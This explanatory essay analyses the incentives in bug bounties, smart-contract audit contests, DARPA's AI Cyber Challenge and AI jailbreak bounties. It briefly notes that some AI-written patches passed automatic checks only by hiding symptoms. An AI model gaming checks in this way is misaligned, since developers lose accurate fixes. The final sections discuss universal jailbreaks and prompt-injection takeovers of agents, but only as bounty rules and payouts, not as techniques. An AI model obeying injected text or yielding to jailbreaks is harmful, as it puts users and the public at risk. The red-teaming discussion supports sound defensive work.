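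The model also assumes that the company running the bounty suffers the damage from an attack. At curl, the maintainers review the reports, but an unreported flaw would mostly harm the people and companies that use the software. A project in that position has reason to adopt stricter rules than its users would want, unless the users help pay for the reviews.

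## Smart-contract audit contests

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it often controls other people's money. *PoCo* (2025) explains that nobody can alter the code after its developers deploy it, so they want to find any flaws before then.

In an audit contest, a project opens its code to outside auditors for a set period and divides a pool of prize money among those who find flaws. The auditors have no competing contract to promote, but because the pool is fixed, each earns more if the judges reject the others' findings.

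The two best-known platforms were Code4rena and Sherlock. Code4rena ran more than 450 contests, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), and Sherlock's *Contests* directory listed 298 in spring 2026. Both have since moved away from the format, so most of the rules below describe past practice.

### From submission to payment

Code4rena ran its contests in four steps:

1. The sponsor, meaning the project that owned the code, put up the prize pool.
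2. For one to three weeks, auditors searched the code and submitted reports. More than 100 took part on average.
3. A judge decided whether each report was valid, how serious the flaw was and which reports described the same flaw. The sponsor could comment, but the judge had the final say.
4. After a 48-hour period for objections, the judge settled the results and the platform divided the pool.

A flaw was "High" if an attacker could steal or destroy assets, and "Medium" if it disrupted the contract or caused losses only under certain conditions. Two reports were duplicates if one reasonable fix would remove both problems. In most contests, auditors without a good record had to supply a working demonstration of the flaw. Judges received a share of the pool.

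### How the platforms divided the pool

If n auditors report the same High flaw, each earns this many points according to Code4rena's *Awarding*:

10 × 0.85^(n − 1) / n

A Medium flaw starts at 3 points, compared with 10 for a High. Sherlock used 5 points for a High and 1 for a Medium, with a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.85. Dividing by n splits the points among the n people who found the flaw, and the 0.85 or 0.9 factor reduces the total as more people find it.

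| Auditors who report the High flaw | Code4rena, points each | Code4rena, all together | Sherlock, points each | Sherlock, all together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.22 | 0.66 | 3.28 |

Code4rena added 30% to the points of the auditor whose report it chose to publish. It then divided the pool among auditors in proportion to their points.

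The payout for a flaw can fall sharply just because more auditors find it. In a sample calculation from Code4rena, one auditor finds a flaw alone, 19 others find a second one, and the judge rates both High. The solo finder earns 4,798.84 USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar). An auditor with full credit for the second flaw earns 17.05 USDC, and all 19 together earn about 201.

### What a rival's rejection is worth

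Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each report a different High flaw that nobody else has found, and the pool is $60,000. Under Sherlock's formula each has 5 of the 15 points. The judge's ruling on Bob's report then changes everyone's pay:

| Ruling on Bob's report | Alice | Bob | Carol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, High | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Downgraded to Medium | $27,273 | $5,455 | $27,273 |
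| Rejected | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Merged with Carol's as a duplicate | $31,579 | $14,211 | $14,211 |

Alice does best if the judge merges Bob's and Carol's reports. A flaw with two finders is worth 4.5 points in total, while Carol's flaw would be worth 5 if Bob's were removed.

With more auditors, each gains less from any one ruling. If an auditor holds a share s of the points and the judge rejects a rival's report that carries a share f, the auditor gains

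s × f/(1 − f) × pool.

In a $100,000 contest, rejecting a report with 5% of the points is worth $526 to an auditor with 10% of the points and $53 to one with 1%. The other auditors collect the rest of the $5,000 without doing anything. This is the free-rider problem again, but here it discourages attacks on honest reports. It discourages the strongest auditors least, because they have the largest shares, and their opinion probably carries the most weight.

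Code4rena weakened this protection by adding rank prizes. It set aside 10% of the main pool for the auditor with the best score for rarely found flaws and another 10% for the best score for valid flaws overall. If the pool is $100,000 and two auditors are nearly level for either prize, one ruling against the leader could win the runner-up $10,000.

### Judges and appeals

According to Sherlock's *Community Judging*, any auditor with at least one valid report could vote on submissions and earn part of a separate pot worth about 8% of the contest's value. In private contests, only the contestants could vote. This resembles the envelope experiment, where students competing for a bonus rated their rivals.

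Each of Sherlock's judges had a reputation score, called signal, which set the weight of their votes and the size of their rewards. The score rose when a vote matched the final outcome and fell when it didn't. An auditor with a 1% share of the points might therefore earn more by voting honestly than by trying to get a rival's report rejected, but a top auditor could gain more from the rejection.

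According to Sherlock's *Judging*, after the vote a lead judge reviewed the controversial reports and announced preliminary results. Auditors then had 24 hours to escalate (ask for another review). The lead judge made the final decision, and a Sherlock employee could overturn it if it was clearly wrong.

Auditors lost 2 points of signal, and no money, when they escalated. Only auditors with at least 100 signal could comment on other people's reports. Signal determines future judging income, but 2 points out of 100 is a small loss when a successful challenge might be worth hundreds of dollars. The deduction also discourages good challenges as much as bad ones, since the rules mention no refund for an auditor who turns out to be right. It doesn't deter auditors who have stopped caring about their score. Sherlock's *Real-Time Judging*, an earlier version of the rules, had no escalation period.

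Code4rena restricted who could object by commenting on reports. For contests from 9 January 2026, auditors with a verified identity could comment on their own reports, but only those with a senior role could comment on anyone else's. Comments couldn't introduce new evidence, auditors couldn't ask friends to comment for them, and staff removed comments that questioned other people's motives. Before that date, only senior auditors could comment.

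Cantina went further. Rao, in *How does competition escalation work?*, a support page that Cantina updated in August 2026, writes that only the person who submitted a finding can escalate it. Cantina can deduct $100 from their future contest earnings if the escalation is invalid. Suppose it always does so. Appealing the rejection of a report worth $2,000 then pays if the chance of success is above 4.8%:

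100 / (2,000 + 100) = 0.048.

For an award of $17, like the one in Code4rena's sample, the chance of success would have to be above 85%. The fine therefore discourages disputes over small awards but has little effect on disputes over large ones. An auditor who doesn't plan to enter another contest can ignore it.

These restrictions prevent most attempts to smear a rival through an appeal, but they also make appeals one-sided. Auditors can argue for their own rejected reports but cannot object when the judge accepts a rival's false one. Code4rena's rules still let the sponsor object. The sponsor has the expertise to do so, but it might also prefer that its code look sound.

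### Keeping out false reports

Sherlock used to charge a USDC penalty for invalid reports but replaced it with two conditions for payment. Auditors needed at least two valid reports over the account's lifetime, and at least 20% of their reports since July 2023 had to be valid. Sherlock explained that it had been receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest.

Under the 20% rule, an auditor with 10 valid reports can submit up to 40 invalid ones and still receive full payment. A 41st puts all payment on hold until the ratio recovers, and then Sherlock pays in full. An auditor well above 20% can therefore submit an extra guess without losing any pay, while one just below it has a strong reason to submit only reports they are sure of.

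Code4rena limited how many reports an auditor could submit per contest, based on the auditor's record, and its judges could disqualify anyone who repeatedly submitted low-quality work. Its 25 USDC deposit applied only to its ordinary bug bounties, which ran separately from the contests.

### Why divide the reward at all?

If a contest paid only the first person to report a flaw, as Google usually does, auditors might rush to report flaws they only half understood. Sharing the reward gives them time to work out how much damage a flaw could do. Under Code4rena's rules, auditors who didn't work this out could lose part of their credit. Sherlock still rewarded speed by setting aside 3% of payouts for the first person to report each valid flaw.

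An equal split alone would not deter auditors from cheating by swapping findings, so the total points for a flaw also shrink as more people report it. Suppose two friends have each found a High flaw that nobody else knows about. Under Sherlock's formula, they have 5 points each. If they swap findings and both report both flaws, each gets 2.25 points per flaw, or 4.5 in total. They therefore do better to keep their findings to themselves or enter as a team, which the formula counts as one auditor.

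The formula also discourages an auditor from submitting the same flaw through two accounts, but only if nobody else has found it. In a post, Electisec questions whether the formula always deters this, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. The table shows how much the points from a flaw change when an auditor submits it twice instead of once.

| Other auditors who found the flaw | Sherlock's formula | Cantina's second formula |
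| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10% | +11% |
| 1 | +20% | +38% |
| 4 | +50% | +68% |

An auditor who also reports a flaw from a second account gets a larger share of its points, and the other finders bear part of the loss from the shrinking total. If at most one other person will report the flaw, the second account pays under Sherlock's formula when the auditor thinks the chance of that report is above 53%. The temptation is therefore greatest for easy flaws, which aren't worth much.

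Cantina has published two formulas. One, in Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, gives 4.5 points each to two finders of a High flaw and 2.7 each to three, which is Sherlock's rule with 10 points in place of 5. The other, from Cantina's scoring rules, gives each finder

10 / (1 + 0.8 × (n − 1)).

Here the total points for a flaw rise slightly with the number of finders, from 10 for one to 11.1 for two and 11.9 for five. An honest auditor loses less when others find the same flaw, but an auditor can always earn more by reporting it again from a second account, even as the sole finder. The platform therefore has to rely on identity checks or on judges who notice similar reports.

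The main argument against sharing rewards is that it pays little for the flaws an attacker is most likely to find. If 19 auditors saw a flaw during a contest, a thief would probably see it too. Yet an auditor who expects to earn $17 has little reason to write a working demonstration, and may leave the flaw to others. It is unlikely that everyone will, because a lone report would earn thousands. Still, the sponsor gets reports of obvious flaws mostly from people who underestimated how many others had seen them.

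Sharing also wastes effort. Nineteen reports tell the sponsor little more than one does, and the judge has to read them all.

### Fixed pools and fixed payments per flaw

Suppose a sponsor offers either a fixed pool of $60,000 or $20,000 for each High flaw, and each flaw has one finder.

| High flaws found | Pool: each finder gets | Pool: sponsor pays | Per flaw: each finder gets | Per flaw: sponsor pays |
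| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 12 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $240,000 |

When a sponsor pays per flaw, auditors have no reason to care how the judge rules on flaws that only other auditors reported, but the sponsor has a reason to reject them, as at Google. With a fixed pool, the sponsor pays the same however many reports the judge accepts, so it can be honest about them, but the auditors become rivals for shares of the pool.

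The pool also pays less per flaw when the code has more flaws, although each may be just as dangerous. If the code is nearly clean, a single Medium flaw can earn the whole pool.

Sponsors dislike paying a full pool for a minor flaw, so many contests made the pool conditional. Zellic, the security company that bought Code4rena in August 2024, according to The Block, described a standard contract that returned 96% of the pool to the sponsor if nobody found a High or Medium flaw. Under that contract, the sponsor gained nothing from most rulings but recovered 96% of the pool if the last remaining Medium was downgraded.

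In September 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, announced an audit contest whose prize pool depended on the most serious flaw found. Sherlock ran the contest, which covered an upgrade called Fusaka. The rules in *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* set the pool at $50,000 if the worst flaw was low in severity, $200,000 if medium and $500,000 if high. The advertised maximum was $2 million.

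A prize pot that grows with the severity of the flaws found gives auditors a reason to help their rivals. Suppose ten auditors have each found a different Medium flaw and split $200,000 equally, earning $20,000 each. If the judge upgrades one of the flaws to High, the pot rises to $500,000. Under Sherlock's usual weights, the auditor who found that flaw gets $178,571 and each of the other nine gets $35,714. All ten would argue for the upgrade, and the sponsor would save $300,000 by blocking it.

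So it matters how clearly the rules define severity. *Ethereum Sherlock 2M USD competition rules*, a post on the research forum ethresear.ch, mocked the definitions. One definition concerned attacks that destroy the deposits of validators, the computers that maintain the ledger. The writer pointed out that an attacker who could do this to 1% of validators could repeat the attack 33 times, and asked what it meant to "trivially" split the network. The complaint was about the rules, not a particular ruling, but with $300,000 between two grades, auditors had good reason to settle such questions before the judging.

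### What the contests produced

*SPECA* (2026) reports that the Fusaka contest, which covered eleven programs that run the Ethereum network, received 366 submissions over four weeks. The judges accepted 101, or 28%. This rate is well above the share of reports that curl confirms as vulnerabilities, but the accepted submissions appear to include minor findings.

A few auditors can win a large part of a pool. Runtime Verification (2024), a company that sells conventional audits and argues against relying on contests alone, notes that one auditor won more than $500,000 of a $1.1 million zkSync contest. These formulas give the largest prizes to auditors who find flaws that everyone else missed, and one such find can easily produce a result like this.

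The judges' accuracy is harder to assess. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) draws on reports from 352 Code4rena contests and calls the platform's identification of bugs relatively authoritative. *On the Shoulders of Giants* recommends the same reports as training data for AI models. Both rely on the judges' verdicts, so they can't show how often a rival's argument or a sponsor's comment led to a wrong verdict. In Gujarat, repeat readings made it possible to check the auditors' accuracy.

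### Contests in late 2026

Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026) reports that Immunefi was taking on Code4rena's clients and auditors, and ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown* (2026) adds that contests already under way would finish as planned. The closure came during a bad period for blockchain finance, so it is weak evidence about whether the payment rules worked.

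AI tools had changed the contests by then. Code4rena ran V12, an AI auditor built by Zellic, on every contest's code and usually published its findings within two days. Auditors earned nothing for reporting the same flaws. Sponsors therefore didn't pay people for flaws that V12 could find, but Zellic, which owned Code4rena, could decide through its own product which findings still earned money.

In August 2026 Sherlock launched Audit Engine, in which AI models, specialised AI auditors and human researchers examine the same code. Sherlock said at the time that it would run alongside contests, but by October its documentation listed the contest rules as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine. An early engagement for the blockchain company Polygon offered a guaranteed reward pool of more than $100,000 and produced 217 valid findings. Sherlock says that AI auditors were among the best performers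 but that no single approach came close to finding everything.

An AI system now judges the contests, and Sherlock measures each participant's "incremental contribution", meaning what that participant found that the others didn't. If pay were based on that measure, auditors would still gain when a rival's overlapping report was rejected, because their own finding would then count as unique.

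## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Audit contests need a judge to decide whether a reported flaw is real. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams earned points for a reported flaw only if it made a program fail, so a computer could settle most claims. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that used AI models to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

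Forty-two teams entered. In the semifinal, seven of them won $2 million each and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom belonged to the winning team or worked for the organisers, give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. The scored round lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The systems searched altered copies of 24 real projects, including curl. The organisers had prepared 63 known flaws, most of them written for the contest so that they could not be in any AI model's training data. The systems could also score by finding real flaws that nobody knew about.

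### How a machine confirms a flaw

Each project came with harnesses, which are short programs that feed data into one part of the software. To report a flaw, a system submitted an input and named the harness that should receive it. The organisers' computers ran the harness on that input, and the flaw counted if the software reliably crashed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required the crash to come from the software, not the harness.

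A team could run the same test before it reported anything, so its system could usually distinguish a real flaw from an invented one. In the earlier inequality, t (the chance of confirmation) was close to 1 for a real flaw and close to 0 for an invented one. False or repetitive reports also took up hardly any human time. One system, Lacrosse, broke down early and submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single planted flaw, a volume that would have overwhelmed the maintainers at curl.

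A team's test could still differ from the organisers'. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. The definition of a flaw was also narrow. A badly designed login procedure that works exactly as its programmers intended doesn't crash, so reporting it would earn nothing.

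Confirming a repair is harder than confirming a flaw. A patch counted if the software still compiled, passed tests of its normal functions and no longer crashed on any input that the teams or organisers had found for that flaw. In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches for the planted flaws. Among the patches that passed automatic checks, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some only hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run.

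### Points for flaws, patches and bundles

Teams earned more for submissions that would save a developer more work. They could also submit a verdict on whether an alert, a written warning from the organisers about a suspected flaw, was correct. They could submit a bundle to state that certain submissions concerned the same flaw.

| Submission | Points if sent at once | Points if sent at the deadline |
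| --- | --- | --- |
| Input that proves a flaw | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on an alert | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of a proof and its patch | 4 | 2 |
| Bundle of a proof, its patch and the matching alert | 7 | 5 |

Points for a proof, patch or verdict fell steadily from full value to half over the time allowed. A bundle's points depended on when the team had submitted the proof and the patch, and a bundle with a wrong pairing lost points.

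### The accuracy multiplier

The organisers multiplied a team's points on each challenge, meaning one version of one project, by

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were right. Inputs that didn't cause a crash counted as wrong, as did patches that fixed nothing or repeated an earlier patch, mistaken verdicts and wrong bundles. Extra crashing inputs for a flaw the team had already proved didn't count either way.

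A team that proves, patches and bundles two flaws without delay makes six correct submissions and earns 24 points before the multiplier.

| Wrong submissions | Share right | Multiplier | Final score | Cost of one more mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 24.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.9996 | 23.99 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.94 | 22.5 | 0.52 |
| 18 | 25% | 0.68 | 16.4 | 0.41 |
| 54 | 10% | 0.34 | 8.3 | 0.12 |

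The first few mistakes barely lower a team's score. Even after six mistakes, a team gains on average by submitting another 6-point patch if it has more than about an 8% chance of being right. The rule therefore did little to discourage honest doubts, unlike the larger fixed penalties in the earlier examples.

The multiplier also did little to deter some kinds of guessing. A very inaccurate team lost less from each new mistake than a moderately inaccurate one. Because the multiplier applied only to points from the same challenge, a team that had earned nothing on a challenge could guess there without risk. If one of its 20 guessed patches was right, it would still earn 1.1 of the 6 points for that patch.

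### How the teams adapted

Zhang and colleagues read the code of all seven systems. Every system submitted its crashing inputs as soon as possible, because repeats didn't reduce accuracy. The systems submitted patches more selectively, since repeated patches counted as mistakes. Four of them calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash.

Three systems also wrote patches for suspected flaws they couldn't prove, but delayed submitting them. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Waiting reduced the points for a correct patch but gave the system time to find a proof.

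The organisers sent out 13 alerts, of which five were false. A correct verdict earned the same whether it confirmed or rejected the alert, so the systems had no reason to favour either answer. But three teams, including the winner, confirmed an alert mainly when they had a matching crash and otherwise gave no verdict, so they never rejected the false ones. Two other teams mostly relied on an AI model's opinion and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, compared with the 8 that a system confirming every alert would have got.

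| Team | Patches counted | Patches right | Score before the multiplier | Points lost | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 63 | 32% | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23% | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75% | 105.3 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
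| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Theori would have come second without the multiplier, so its mistakes cost it $1.5 million. Most of those mistakes came in bursts on a few challenges, probably because its system wrote many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Trail of Bits (2025) credits its result to pairing flaws accurately with correct patches, and all 19 of its bundles were right.

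The ranking reflects the systems' reliability more than the effect of incentives. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems. Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout.

### Rivals with nothing to accuse each other of

The teams competed for ranked prizes but were not asked to assess each other's work. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, notes that each system worked separately on the organisers' projects. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the systems attacked each other's programs.

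A team also earned full points for a flaw even if other teams had found it too. So when the organisers rejected a rival's report, a team might rise in the ranking but earned no extra points, whereas an auditor in a contest with a shared pool can earn more when a rival's report is rejected. Teams could not argue for a rejection either.

Teams could hurt rivals in one indirect way. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a team's crashing inputs could defeat other teams' patches and reduce those teams' accuracy. This criticism was accurate, because the input had to cause a real crash that the rival's patch failed to stop. It earned the critic no extra points. Sending another input for the same flaw could lower the critic's score, because the organisers scored only the last one and later inputs were worth less. The systems also couldn't see their rivals' patches, so they couldn't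 target a particular one.

### What the systems found and missed

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these counts out of 70, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives rates of 86% and 68%, which are consistent with the total of 63 that Zhang and colleagues count. In the semifinal, which used a different set of flaws, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA also announced that the systems had found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

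DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task and total spending at $359,000. That implies more than 2,300 successful tasks, so the count presumably includes many submissions about the same flaws. The total comes to about $4,500 for each of the 79 different flaws found, planted and real.

Unlike a bounty alone, planting a known number of flaws lets the payer see what the critics missed. Nine of the 63 planted flaws escaped every system. Two of the missed flaws in curl lay behind several steps of encryption or encoding that the AI models couldn't complete without error. Others made a program that reads PDF files hang, and the systems mistook several different hangs for the same flaw.

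The detection rate can also give an estimate of how many real flaws remain, assuming that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If the systems found 86% of the real flaws too, then their 25 came from a total of about 29, and about four remain. But the assumption is doubtful. Ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on random variations of its input, could find 34 of the planted flaws without any AI model. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg describes one of the flaws planted in curl, in code for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl", as "rather crude".

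Planted flaws also give critics a new way to cheat, by looking for signs of planting instead of flaws. A system could have compared the organisers' version of curl with the public one and examined whatever had changed. DARPA threatened to disqualify teams for doing this or for trying to recognise the organisers' programming style. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, so a system couldn't assume there was one to find.

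The systems have since searched unmodified software, where maintainers have to confirm the flaws. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, reports that Fuzzing Brain's system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them so far.

### Why one planted flaw can be enough

Planted flaws may also persuade critics to search in the first place. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, show this with a model of a bug bounty:

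1. The payer has a fixed budget for prizes. It sets a prize for each real flaw that may exist, and it can plant flaws with prizes of their own.
2. Each hunter knows what a search would cost them and decides whether to make one.
3. A hunter who searches has a certain chance of finding each flaw. If several hunters find the same one, a random draw decides who gets the prize.

With one possible real flaw and one planted flaw, a hunter searches if the cost is below

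v × μ × Φ(q) + v_a × Φ(q_a).

Here v is the prize for the real flaw, μ is the chance that it exists, q is the probability that each searcher finds it, and Φ(q) is the chance that this hunter finds it and wins the prize. The second term is the equivalent for the planted flaw, with prize v_a and probability q_a. It has no μ because the planted flaw certainly exists, and the payer can make that flaw so easy to find that q_a is 1. A dollar offered for the planted flaw therefore attracts more hunters than a dollar offered for the real one, and those hunters may also find the real flaw.

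One planted flaw is enough because its only purpose is to attract hunters. A payer that planted two would do at least as well by putting the whole prize on the easier one.

Gersbach and colleagues work through a case with two hunters. If one unit in their example is $10,000, each hunter's cost is equally likely to be anything up to $10,000. The real flaw has an even chance of existing, and a searcher has an even chance of finding it. The payer has a budget of $5,000 and values finding the flaw at $20,000.

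| | Real flaw only | With one planted flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that each hunter searches | 12% | 22% |
| Chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Average prizes paid | $294 | $988 |
| Payer's average gain after prizes | $882 | $1,111 |

The payer can get the results in the second column by offering about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one that every searcher finds. (The prizes printed in the paper, 4/14 and 3/14 of a unit, would attract slightly more searchers than is best for the payer.) With a budget above about $9,400, the planted flaw adds nothing because a larger prize for the real flaw is enough. Planting a flaw helps most when the budget is tight and real flaws are likely or costly.

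In the earlier example, one plan in ten had a flaw and a search cost 5, so the bounty had to exceed 50 before anyone would search. With a planted flaw that every search finds, the bounty could stay at 20 if the prize for the planted flaw were just over 3.

The result depends on the assumption that hunters search fully or not at all. In the model, a hunter attracted by the planted flaw does a full search and has the usual chance of finding the real one. An actual hunter might stop after finding the planted flaw, which happens sooner if it is easier to find. The payer can make it harder to find, but it then attracts fewer hunters. Gersbach and colleagues don't test the model on real hunters.

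Hunters also have to trust the payer. If the prize for a planted flaw is smaller, the payer can save money by claiming that a real flaw was planted. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the payer publish a cryptographic commitment before the search. This is like a sealed envelope whose contents the payer can't change. The payer opens it at the end to show which flaw it planted.

A planted flaw could also help with a flood of false reports like the one curl received, since the payer could first read the reports from hunters who had found the planted flaw. But curl could hardly plant a security hole in code already in use, so the method suits a test copy or an unreleased product.

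## Rewards for breaking AI safeguards

AI developers now pay outsiders for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Unlike the flaws in DARPA's contest, a jailbreak doesn't make a program crash. Most of the money is for universal jailbreaks, in which a single method works on a wide range of dangerous questions.

In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about to test one. People who hunt for jailbreaks usually have no model of their own to promote, so they have little reason to smear the one they are testing. However, the developer offering the model also pays the rewards and judges the reported flaws.

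### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI systems that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of these systems, in which outsiders had to get Claude to answer a fixed list of forbidden questions.

| | Prototype | Public demo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two months | Seven days in February 2025 |
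| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Participants who answered every question | None with a single jailbreak | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

The prototype's perfect record is less impressive because the system also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic improved it before release.

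On the third day of the demo, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed until the sixth day, and then four participants did. Two won the advertised prizes, and Anthropic also paid the other two, who hadn't qualified. It paid $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised, which is the best evidence here that a developer won't always look for excuses not to pay. The payments averaged about $15 per hour of participants' time, but 335 of the 339 participants earned nothing.

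The AI model Claude did the first round of grading by comparing each answer with one that an unprotected model had given to the same question and deciding whether the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later worked out that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader. Most people affected had tried again. For the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, Anthropic fixed the errors and regraded their submissions.

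Those error rates are small, but they measure only whether the grader applied its own standard. The grader might have failed an accurate answer that differed from the unprotected model's answer, or passed a wrong answer that repeated the same details. Anthropic's staff also had to decide which successes were universal. They ruled one borderline partly because the participant had to change the method substantially for some questions, and a $20,000 prize could have depended on that ruling.

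Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, although it would normally respond to repeated attempts.

### What the current programmes pay for

Anthropic (2025) raised its maximum reward to $25,000 that May for an invitation-only test of unreleased classifiers. It said it limited the number of participants so that it could respond to them quickly. The test ended on 18 May, and a continuing programme replaced it four days later.

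Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted applicants receive free access to a copy of the latest model and its classifiers, and a private list of questions about biological threats. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric, pays on a sliding scale, and decides what counts as harmful at its "sole criteria and discretion". In mid-2026 it opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, but announced no payment amounts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of that model by 30 June, three weeks after its release.

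OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has run a series of similar bounties for biology:

| Announced | Model | Questions | For one prompt that answers them all | Other awards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 for answering all ten with several prompts |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
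| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not announced | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

The first two programmes also allowed smaller discretionary awards. OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme when it doubled the reward in July, but did not say whether anyone had won the earlier rewards.

The demand for a single prompt is strict because the model's answers vary. In the GPT-5 round, OpenAI (2025) required the prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering the moderation system. If a prompt gets a good answer to any one question 80% of the time, it will answer five questions in a row about 33% of the time and ten in a row about 11% of the time. Cutting the test from ten questions to five therefore made it much easier to pass, provided the questions were no harder.

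The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first test sought only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Developers can answer that making a weapon takes many steps, so help with one is much less useful to an attacker than help with all of them.

The narrow target also gives hunters a reason to hold back partial successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak. Someone who had answers to four of the five questions could report them and hope for a smaller award, or say nothing and work on the fifth. If that person had a one-in-five chance of finishing first, waiting was worth $5,000 on average, and it would be worth $10,000 if the prize were $50,000. Doubling the top prize therefore gives hunters more reason to hold back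 partial successes, unless the smaller awards grow too.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for other safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers AI agents (models that browse the web or use other software on a person's behalf), leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around account restrictions. An attacker can sometimes take over someone else's agent with text that the agent reads, and OpenAI accepts a report of such an attack only if it works at least 50% of the time.

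This programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns such as the biology bounties. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the maximum reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a clear recommended fix. OpenAI decides the amount.

Under the rule, a hunter can find a real and harmful fault and earn nothing. Suppose a piece of text takes over an agent once in every 20 tries. If 10,000 people's agents read it, the attacker controls about 500 of them. Another text works 60% of the time, but only 100 agents read it, so the attacker controls about 60. Only the second fault meets the threshold for a reward.

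The next table compares the 50% rule with a payment that grows with the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If p is the chance of success on each try, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^20.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Tries the payer needs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Payment under the 50% rule | Payment based on 20 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
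| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 | $0 | $1,366 |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 59 | $0 | $4,811 |
| 1 in 5 | 99% | 14 | $0 | $7,414 |
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 5 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

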